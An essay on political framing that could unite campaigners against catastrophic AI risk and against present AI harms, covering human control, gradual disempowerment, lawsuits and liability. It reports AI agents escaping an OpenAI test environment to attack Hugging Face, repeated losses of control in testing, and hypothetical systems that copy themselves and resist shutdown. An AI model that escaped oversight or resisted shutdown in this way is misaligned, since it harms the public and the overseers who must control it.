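# Umbrella frames that could unite catastrophic-risk and present-harm concerns about AI

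## What a master frame is and how to judge one

In the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), an umbrella frame is an account of what is wrong with AI development that people with different fears could all campaign under. These fears fall roughly into two groups. Some people worry about catastrophic risk, meaning that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, either through misuse or through what the systems do by themselves. Others object to present harms, which AI already causes or many people expect it to cause soon, such as job loss, damage to children, surveillance, discrimination and higher power bills.

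A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes a catastrophic risk: a superintelligent system, one that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown, so its builders would have created a weapon that controls itself. An example of a present harm is an employer's biased screening software rejecting a qualified applicant. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, mention automated decisions of this kind about jobs, credit and criminal records, and complain that "misalignment", a term safety researchers favour, makes them sound milder than they are. The rejected applicant and someone who fears extinction may well want rules for the same companies.

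Yet the two groups have mostly worked apart, and sometimes against each other. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers criticized the letter for putting speculative dangers ahead of harms the industry was already causing. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about probability. One camp expects that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while the other thinks this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, and disputes about urgency, money and good faith follow. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a complaint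 from each side. The "distraction argument" is that existential risk draws talent and funding away from people whom AI is already hurting, and the "scoping argument" is that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to act on. Resentment over resources has lasted. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said of a conference meant to join the fields that "the safety groups have money and presence".

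Research papers show little contact between the two camps, but also little open hostility. Roytburg and Miller looked at 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between camps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model classify about 3,500 papers. It labelled 95.4% "disengagement" and only 32 papers "radical confrontation". A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, which is probably true of most technical papers on any subject, so disengagement isn't necessarily a snub. Campaigners may behave differently from researchers.

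### Frames and master frames

Sociologists who study protest use "frame" to mean an account of what is wrong, who is to blame, what should be done and why anyone should act. The idea goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman. Robert Benford and David Snow did much to adapt it to social movements. *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (Benford 1997) repeats their 1992 definition, in which a frame "simplifies and condenses the 'world out there'" by picking out some events and conditions as the ones that matter.

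According to Benford and Snow's *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000), a frame has three tasks. It has to diagnose a problem and assign blame for it, propose a remedy or at least a plan of attack, and give people a motive to act, because they can agree with a diagnosis and still do nothing. The tasks constrain one another. Someone who traces the harm to biased training data will ask for audits, while someone who traces it to a race towards uncontrollable systems will want the race stopped and would consider an audit irrelevant. Motives can also conflict. Activists against nuclear weapons who emphasized the severity and urgency of the threat came to feel less able to do anything about it, and compensated by appealing to duty.

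Most frames belong to one movement, but a master frame is general enough for several movements to state their own grievances in its terms. The standard example is "rights". The civil rights movement in the American South diagnosed segregation as the denial of something Black citizens were already owed, demanded that government secure it, and gave people a reason to march that did not depend on pity or favour. This pattern is not specific to race, and Oliver and Johnston, in *What a Good Idea! Frames and Ideologies in Social Movement Research*, trace it from the southern movement to other racial and ethnic movements and the women's movement, and then to gay rights, animal rights and student rights. Both sides of the abortion conflict also adopted it, one arguing for the fetus's right to life and the other for the woman's right to control her own body. Groups that share a master frame may therefore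 have almost no beliefs in common, and they need not be allies.

Breadth helps a frame recruit. Benford and Snow cite a study of Chile in which the left's master frame of the 1950s and 1960s covered only working-class issues and had no place for feminism, while the "return to democracy" frame of the 1980s left room for feminists and others to bring their own complaints. They also cite a hypothesis, from research on West German protest campaigns, that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, but only if people can see a plausible connection between the problems. An umbrella frame for AI therefore has to explain what connects problems such as a biased hiring tool and a machine that resists shutdown, because the connection isn't obvious.

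How far a master frame spread is a poor measure of its quality. Benford admits that scholars use the term in several senses, some far from the original, and warns against the field's habit of starting from a successful movement and working backward to the frame its activists happened to use. One study that Benford and Snow report found that even "rights" prevailed inside the civil rights movement because of who controlled the funding, whom political elites listened to and which organisations the authorities repressed, rather than because it resonated best.

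### Shared enemy, shared demand, shared diagnosis

People can join forces against a company without wanting the same thing from it. Much of the AI safety field grew out of the effective altruism movement, and a post on that movement's forum, *We are fighting a shared battle*, appeals to a shared enemy. It argues that the AI companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, are the source of whichever harms worry you, and that the answer is to build a coalition with power of its own.

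A shared demand is different from a master frame. Leicht points out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united a very mixed crowd behind a single policy that they wanted for many different reasons, and it won. But the crowd could not easily have moved on to another issue together, and Leicht takes the weak numbers of UKIP, the anti-EU party, in the years after the referendum as a sign that it did not. Another forum post, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, recommends seeking roughly this sort of common ground, where the partners' reasons "don't fully overlap".

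A shared diagnosis is agreement about what is wrong and what is causing it. People who share one can still divide over what to do. Opponents of the death penalty in the United States agreed that executions should stop but split into abolitionists and litigators, with the litigators concentrating on saving clients one at a time. People can also agree on a problem but disagree about whom to blame, as nuclear disarmament groups did when they fell out over whether to blame the arms industry, capitalism or the superpowers. And people may direct their anger at someone other than those they hold responsible. Dutch farmers in one survey that Benford and Snow describe held the European Union responsible for their troubles but were angry at the Dutch government or at politics in general.

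An AI coalition that shares only an enemy can force one company to back down and then watch a competitor train the same system. One that shares only a demand has no way to decide what to ask for next once its law passes or the technology makes that law obsolete. With a shared diagnosis, members could work out what to ask for as the facts change, but a diagnosis is harder to agree on than an enemy or a demand, because the two camps disagree about whether uncontrollable AI is likely at all. An umbrella frame probably has to settle for a partial diagnosis, such as "companies are building systems faster than anyone can control them", and let each group fill in the consequence it fears.

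### Four tests

Whether such a frame would do anything about catastrophic risk, and whether anyone else would want it, depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the frame name catastrophic risk?
2. Does it demand something that would bind a developer whose products had harmed no customer?
3. Could governments meet every one of its demands and leave catastrophic risk where it was?
4. Does it give other constituencies (groups with their own reason to act on AI, such as parents, unions, churches or consumer groups) a reason of their own to join?

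A good umbrella needs a "no" to the question about unchanged risk and a "yes" to the rest.

Naming the risk is the easiest of these criteria to meet and the least informative, since a campaign can mention extinction in its preamble and never return to it. It still matters, because negotiators can drop an unnamed concern without anyone noticing.

The question about the harmless developer is there because a catastrophe can happen without smaller injuries coming first. A laboratory could have a spotless record with its customers, or could keep its most dangerous system for internal use and have no customers for it. Nobody can use lawsuits or compensation to restrain that laboratory until something has gone wrong, when it may be too late for anyone to sue. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.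 A ban like this would bind the laboratory from the start.

The question about unchanged risk is still needed. A law requiring every chatbot to be tested before release for whether it deepens suicidal thoughts would bind a developer who has harmed nobody, and it would be worth having, but it would not change the danger from a self-copying system. Conversely, very heavy liability forbids nothing in advance, but it might make a laboratory more cautious and so lower the risk somewhat. A frame that does badly on the question about unchanged risk is open to absorption, in which the broad frame keeps its supporters but loses the separate claim and remedy for catastrophic risk.

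This is also the question on which honest people will differ most, because the answer depends on how they think a catastrophe would come about. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) allows for both a sudden disaster with a rogue AI and a slow one in which humans lose their power to machines. Someone who expects the slow version could reasonably think that a law that keeps people in their jobs reduces catastrophic risk, while someone who expects the sudden version would not.

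The same essay shows why the question about other constituencies is needed. It names extinction and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, which would very likely reduce the risk. But it also calls all other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct", which tells a union organiser that the members' jobs come second. Everyone has an interest in avoiding extinction, but that interest motivates only people who already believe the danger is real. An umbrella frame is meant to bring in people who don't believe it or haven't thought about it.

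"Make tech safe" is a deliberately weak slogan. It does not name catastrophic risk, and "tech" includes phones and doorbells. It makes no demand on anyone, including a harmless developer. Vicari (2023), in *Frame semantic grammars*, analyses campaign texts partly by their pronouns, treating statements about what "they" do as diagnosis and statements about what "we will" do as remedy; this slogan has neither pronoun. Governments could satisfy it with age checks, content filters and a privacy law while the race to superintelligence continued. It looks strongest on who else might join, since parents, privacy campaigners and consumer groups could all repeat it. But it would give them no reasons beyond those they already had, and some would still refuse. Chen, in *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, urges people who care about AI's real-world harms to resist the broad banner of "AI safety", arguing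 that it risks building a technical bureaucracy that leaves companies' constant taking of data unchallenged.

A longer slogan, "make tech safe, and let nobody build a machine that people cannot switch off", would do better. The added clause refers to a loss of control and applies to every developer, whatever its record. If governments enforced it, at least one route to catastrophe would be harder, though the parents would gain nothing more from it.

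### The candidates

Campaigners have proposed three frames with better prospects than that. The first is keeping humans in control. ControlAI (2026), a nonprofit that works to avert extinction from superintelligence, wants to build "the coalition that keeps humanity in control", and Keep the Future Human's *We must not build AI to replace humans* calls for blocking human-level and superhuman AI while people still can. The second is holding AI companies accountable to courts and voters, which starts from shared opposition to the companies and tries to turn it into legal duties. The third and broadest is being pro-human. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI*, Anthony Aguirre calls what this frame opposes Silicon Valley's "reckless race-to-replace humans".

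Some people think nobody should build an umbrella frame. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the safety field to get what it wants, but Leicht thinks a broad movement would drift towards general hostility to technology or corporations. Leicht would prefer narrow organisations that each speak credibly for one group on one issue. Chen, by contrast, distrusts the safety label because it might damage the campaign against present harms.

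## Keeping humans in control

ControlAI and Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, see losing control of AI as the catastrophe itself. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* describes superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation" and warns that it could arrive before 2030. The group argues that governments should prohibit such a system everywhere because nobody has a method for containing it, so it could cause human extinction wherever it is built. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti (2026) calls for them to do so before "another warning shot".

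Part of this argument is true by definition. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* defines superintelligent systems partly by their ability to "escape human oversight", and nobody could reliably control a system that can escape control. Whether the laboratories are close to building such a system is an open question, though ControlAI thinks they may be. It also accepts that many AI systems are benign, so its supporters don't have to oppose the technology as a whole.

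Aguirre (2023) makes a similar demand in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he revised in 2025. In the summary, he argues that if the present AI race goes on much longer, its "inevitable winner" will be AI itself, as a faster, smarter and cheaper alternative to people in the economy, in thinking, in decisions and eventually in control of civilization. He wants governments to close the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, and points out that they already limit nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. Under *Engineering the future*, he adds that people should keep building many other forms of AI, provided that these remain tools.

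Human control could work as an umbrella frame because Aguirre's prediction begins with the economy and everyday decisions. An algorithm sets a warehouse worker's shifts, an insurer's software refuses a patient's treatment, and a soldier has a few seconds to check a target that a machine has picked. In each case a machine has in effect made the decision, and the person affected cannot find anyone able or willing to overrule it. ControlAI fears the same situation with nobody left who could overrule the machine. The frame therefore plausibly connects a biased hiring tool to a machine that resists shutdown. The online campaign group Ekō draws on familiar objects in its petition *Say No To Reckless AI*, which says that nuclear plants have shutdown protocols, aeroplanes have manual overrides and even a smoke detector has a test button. The campaign site Stop the Race to Replace Humans carries the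 petition along with the Pro-Human AI Declaration's demand for off-switches.

The connection is weaker than it looks, though, because the insurer could still switch off its software. The patient has lost control to the insurer, whereas in ControlAI's scenario the patient, the insurer and the government have all lost control to the AI.

### Three meanings of control

"Human control" can mean technical control, which is people's ability to stop or correct an AI system. People who fear extinction care most about it, but security officials and companies have their own reasons to want machines that stop when told. The remedy is a reliable way to shut systems down, tests to show that it works, and a ban on any system that nobody knows how to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed such a ban. His bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police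 the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

It can also mean case-by-case control, where a person decides each loan, diagnosis or military strike. Borrowers, patients, doctors and soldiers have an obvious interest in this, and the usual remedy is a rule that a human must sign off, or a right to appeal to one. Human control isn't always a benefit, since a doctor's sign-off helps the patient only if the doctor catches more errors than he or she introduces. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay mostly about a different danger, points out that people are often selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and warns that refusing to hand decisions to AI that really shares human aims could be a grave mistake.

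Collective control is the broadest of the three. People have it when they can act together to steer the economy and the state, by voting, striking, buying or refusing to buy. Unions, churches and democracy campaigners care about it even when every machine works as its owner intended. Remedies for its loss are much harder to write into a bill. Possible remedies include taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own, and faster and more representative democratic processes.

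Suppose a government adopts a rule that a human officer must approve every military strike. A targeting system proposes forty targets in an hour, and the officer approves or rejects each one. The government now has case-by-case control over its strikes. But the rule does not require that anyone be able to shut the targeting system down, and it does not cover the next model being trained by the laboratory that built the system. If that model copies itself onto outside servers and resists deletion, nobody has broken the rule, because the model has not launched a strike. The rule has some value, since it might keep a rogue system from firing those particular weapons, but it would not help anyone stop the system.

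The other combinations are also possible. If a ship's automatic gun fires at incoming missiles without human approval but the captain can switch it off at any time, the captain has technical control but not case-by-case control. A dictator whose machines always obey and whose loyal officers approve every strike has both, but the population still has no collective control.

### From lost jobs to lost control

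Most people who worry about their jobs are not worrying about extinction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, supply a theoretical link between the two, by arguing that humanity could lose control of its own civilization without any AI system rebelling. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
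2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly all of that work.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in the work anyway lose ground to those that do not.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people with less money and leverage are less able to insist.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies grown rich on AI use their money to shape policy and public opinion.
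6. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to feed themselves, and they cannot reverse it.

The least familiar claim is that institutions serve people because they depend on those people. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of "rentier states", governments that live on oil revenue or other rents. A government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and can use the rents to keep the elite and the army loyal. Other governments needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. They also relied on police officers and soldiers who could refuse orders. If AI generates the tax revenue, does the work and staffs the security forces, all of these reasons to serve people weaken at once.

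On this account, a worker whom AI replaces loses some leverage as well as a wage. One worker's leverage is negligible, but the American economy still consists largely of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century and that consumers account for about 70% of spending. If both shares fell towards zero, strikes would no longer stop production and boycotts would do little financial damage.

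People might not notice at first that they are losing control, because they could be getting richer. Suppose that people direct 95% of an economy's wealth, and AI systems under no real human direction hold the other 5%. If the people's wealth grows by 5% a year and the AI systems' wealth grows by 20%, after thirty years the people have more than four times as much as they began with, but direct only about a quarter of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to obtain necessities even though the economy appears to be booming.

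*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues against the idea that machines would hold even the 5%. When wages disappear, income goes by default to the AI systems' human owners. They can have AI invest for them, and governments could tax any money that machines did earn. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have strong reasons to keep their power, and advisers clever enough to warn them if they were about to lose it. The essay therefore expects that either the AI will turn out to have aims of its own or a small group of people will end up with nearly all the power. It guesses that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than these outcomes.

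Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this. Ownership and redistribution both depend on the state, since the state enforces property rights and collects the tax. People who live on payments from a government that doesn't need their work depend on its goodwill, so the economic fix moves the problem into politics. Owning a great deal at the start may not be enough either. The English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Defenders of the argument also cite British tax collectors, who work in the name of a king with almost no say over the money. That example is weaker than it sounds, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were impossible to miss.

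The objection seems strong against the claim that every human would lose power, but much weaker against the claim that most would. A laid-off worker might not care whether a few hundred owners are in charge or no humans are. But the difference matters a lot for an umbrella frame, because control by a few hundred owners is a problem of power among humans, which a superintelligence ban would only partly address.

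Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind show a society sliding into catastrophe with no serious opposition, although people have repeatedly fought over new technologies and changed their course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would organise in time, and answer that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest while companies lobby against restrictions. Neither side can settle this from history, since no earlier technology could replace nearly all human work. But if Jedlička is right, a popular campaign to keep humans in control could help prevent such a catastrophe.

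The research points to different demands for such a campaign. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the same path from job losses to people who cannot afford to live, and suggests that much of the protection would have to come late on that path, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a comfortable population can still have lost its influence. They recommend rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect these to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because any company or country that ignored them would gain an advantage. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. A union that wins generous payments for displaced workers might therefore meet its members' most urgent need but leave them with less leverage than before.

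### Endorsing control cheaply

Hardly anyone in public life is against human control of AI. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the draft's aim as meaningful human control over the development of superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview for *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training,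 and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Two months later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to China's account of the talks, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of joint guardrails but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

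Campaigners could fairly call some of this a success. Microsoft's draft concerns technical control, the kind that ControlAI cares about, and it gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. If a Microsoft model resists shutdown in a test, Microsoft can't say that accepting shutdown was never part of the standard. China and the United States agree on little about AI, but a shared phrase may make a later treaty easier to negotiate.

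Yet Microsoft and ControlAI, which both value control, disagree about whether anyone knows how to control superintelligence. Microsoft proposes to develop it and keep it under control. ControlAI thinks nobody knows how to do that, and concludes that nobody should build it. A clause telling a model to accept shutdown describes what its developer hopes for, and the two sides dispute whether training can ensure this in a system smarter than its trainers. The agreement that Bessent described does even less to address catastrophic risk, because it amounts to the rule about strikes. Both governments could comply fully and still race each other to superintelligence.

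Responses to campaigners' more demanding requests are more revealing. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the same month as Microsoft's draft, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government answered that this was not the right approach. That September, world leaders at the United Nations called for coordination and a more measured pace. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Aguirre welcomed the calls but said that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. The campaign has made its goal respectable, but most of the powerful people who share that goal have not accepted the remedy.

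### Which humans?

If the people who control an AI want to spy on a population or stay in power permanently, a machine that obeys them perfectly is more dangerous than one that sometimes refuses. Kulveit and colleagues note that rulers would find controllable AI attractive because, unlike human officials, it builds no power base and does not challenge orders out of conviction. Technical control can therefore work against collective control. Many people seem to have the danger from humans in mind. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI and 33% worried more about autonomous agents.

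Campaigners have begun to specify who should control AI. Ekō's *The Human Statement*, a petition with 340,000 signatures, demands "meaningful human control" and explains this as keeping people, not tech companies, in charge of AI. This wording brings in anyone who distrusts the companies. It also shifts the complaint from AI that nobody can stop to companies that nobody has restrained. A new regulator or a public seat on the board might therefore satisfy people who object to a company, even while it was still training its next AI system.

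Aguirre has a better answer for the most extreme case. He argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it, a claim he repeats in the subtitle of his later essay *Control Inversion*. If he is right, a would-be dictator who built one would soon lose power to it. If he is wrong, and someone could control such a system, that person would have more power than any nation. A ban on superintelligence guards against both possibilities, while an off-switch guards only against the first. But neither would do much about a government that uses ordinary, obedient AI to watch its citizens. For that, people need courts, elections and limits on surveillance, which a frame that refers only to "humans" leaves out.

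### How the frame does on the four tests

The answers depend heavily on which kind of control a campaign is asking for.

| Demand | Names catastrophic risk? | Binds a developer who has harmed no customer? | Could governments meet it and leave the risk unchanged? | Gives others their own reason to join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical control, through a ban on superintelligence | Yes | Yes | No, if they enforce it everywhere; a gradual loss of influence could continue | Some, mostly through distrust of the industry |
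| Case-by-case control, through required human approval | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Collective control, through taxes, limits on AI ownership and stronger democracy | Only if campaigners explain the link | Partly | Yes, if the catastrophe comes suddenly | Yes |

ControlAI's version does well on every point that concerns catastrophic risk, and a government could not satisfy it with a review board for loans. The approval rules that patients and soldiers might want do badly on the same points, and they are the easiest thing for a government to offer. A coalition that asked only for "human control" could get what it asked for without any laboratory changing its plans. A person would sign every loan refusal and every military strike, and ministers would announce that humans are in charge. That would be absorption, even though the coalition had kept its slogan. Campaigners can make it less likely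 by always pairing the phrase with the ban.

It is unclear whether ControlAI's own version gives people who don't already fear extinction a reason to support it, but there is some evidence that it does. Food & Water Watch, a group better known for campaigning on food and water, has taken up the Sanders bill. Its petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, cites scientists who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%. But the petition opens by declaring that the AI industry is out of control, and a supporter could share that complaint about companies without believing anything about superintelligence.

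## Holding AI companies accountable to courts and voters

The Food & Water Watch petition opens with the complaint that the AI industry is out of control, and a campaign can be based on that complaint alone. People who frame the problem as one of accountability say that AI companies endanger others without answering to anyone for it, and that courts or legislatures should hold them accountable.

Supporters of this frame don't have to accept any forecast about AI. A juror can decide whether a chatbot contributed to a boy's death without having a view on whether or when superintelligence will arrive. The frame also places responsibility on a company, whose directors could have decided differently and which has money to pay for the harm. Most people already expect carmakers and drug companies to be held accountable in this way, and many distrust the leaders of AI companies in particular.

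Families, consumer groups and state governments have all sued AI companies on this basis. Unions fit this frame less well. In 2025 the California Labor Federation sponsored a bill to stop employers from letting software alone decide whom to discipline or fire. The governor vetoed the bill, which would have bound employers who use AI but required no changes from AI laboratories.

### The families' lawsuits

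In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversation with one of the chatbots. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for some of the claims and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

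The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, though the court documents did not disclose the terms, as Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports. Character.AI had by then barred under-18s from open-ended chat, and the lawsuits probably contributed to that decision. But the next family to sue has only a helpful early ruling to rely on, because no verdict determined whether the company was responsible.

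Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and OpenAI denied responsibility. Many similar suits followed. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that brings such cases, opened its announcement of three new suits by quoting a parent who said that because OpenAI may talk to children, "I can no longer talk to mine". One of the three suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT led Mathias to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer.

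The parent's sentence shows how the frame attracts supporters. Anyone can understand the loss and see whom the parent blames, and most people will want to do something about it, but the sentence doesn't specify what they should do. When Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025, senators of both parties could sympathize without agreeing on a law.

The cases against OpenAI remain unresolved. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts a dozen earlier complaints from Tech Justice Law and its partners, many of which California's courts have combined into one coordinated proceeding. On December 1, 2026, KQED said the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

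State officials have followed the families. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 into ChatGPT's alleged role in a university shooting, according to University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) presents the suit as the first by a state against the company. The suit names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida wants damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation. These officials had reason to think that juries would be receptive. In March, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a child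 safety case, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other users its products were safe when they were not. Although the lawsuits are mostly about children and consumers, they also raise concerns about loss of control. The states complain about "rogue" agents, AI systems that acted on their own and committed computer crimes, and Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests its agents.

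### Loss of control goes to court

The states were referring to an attack in July 2026. Hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In November, two sets of plaintiffs cited the attack in lawsuits filed four days apart in the same San Francisco court. Both sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, but they disagree about what went wrong.

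Four nonprofits, whose work ranges from consumer protection and child safety to AI risk, have sued to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former New Jersey attorney general. In that job he helped lead a coalition of states that wrote to thirteen companies about harm from chatbots, according to an announcement by the Pennsylvania Attorney General.

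The nonprofits do mention extinction, but they cite public forecasts by the defendants' own chief executives, which the companies can hardly dismiss as science fiction. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

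The lawsuit will be hard to win. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that existing law already forbids these practices, for instance as a danger to public health. They also need to show that they have lost something themselves, and argue that they had to divert resources from other work. No court has ruled, and a judge may well decide that freezing an industry is a job for Congress.

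California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone on November 16, after an investigation that began with the Hugging Face attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In their *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta's lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. They argue that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and did not monitor them properly. They add that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

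Bonta's suit looks easier to win, because judges have long experience with cases against careless companies. But it implies that a careful company could run the same kind of experiment. The nonprofits deny this, arguing that nobody has a reliable way to control such systems. A more secure test environment with better monitoring would address much of California's complaint, but not the nonprofits' or ControlAI's.

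### Paying afterwards or proving safety first

Accountability can come after harm, through damages, fines and prison sentences, or before it, through duties to test a system, let auditors inspect it or get a regulator's approval. In their letter to the thirteen companies, the states asked for both, since safety testing comes before any injury and a recall usually follows one. Criminal penalties can enforce either kind. A law could let courts jail an executive whose product killed someone, or who lied to an inspector about a model that had hurt nobody.

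An advantage of liability is that officials don't need to know which precautions work. The company knows its own systems best, and if it must pay for the damage, it has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans an experiment with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. Because the company could pay the full $100 billion, its expected liability is also $1 billion, and it should be willing to spend up to that much on prevention.

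Now suppose the possible damage is $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The expected harm rises to $1 trillion. But the company cannot pay out more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected liability is at most 1% of that, or $10 billion, which is a hundredth of the expected harm. If a safeguard costing $50 billion would halve the risk, it would reduce the expected harm to other people by $500 billion but the company's expected liability by only $5 billion. A company that considered nothing else would leave the safeguard out.

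Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Expected liability is the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage or the company's worth, whichever is smaller, so once the damage is large enough to bankrupt the company, any further damage costs it nothing. Even this calculation overstates liability, because it assumes that courts always identify the culprit and award the full amount, and after an extinction there would be no courts. The company's owners have their own reason to avoid extinction, but they bear only their own share of the loss. If the accident would destroy the company anyway, the threat of a lawsuit adds no deterrence.

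Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, since an insurer would insist on safeguards before selling a policy. But Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs cite Anthropic's November 2026 filing for its share offering, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required reactor operators to carry insurance and capped their liability. The government does not rely on that insurance to keep reactors safe, and it requires every operator to have a licence.

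Duties that apply before harm occurs avoid the bankruptcy problem, but they require officials to know what to look for. A dangerous model could pass an audit because the auditors had no test for the ability that made it dangerous. ControlAI would object that no adequate test exists for superintelligence, in which case an honest regulator would have to refuse every application.

### Charging for near misses

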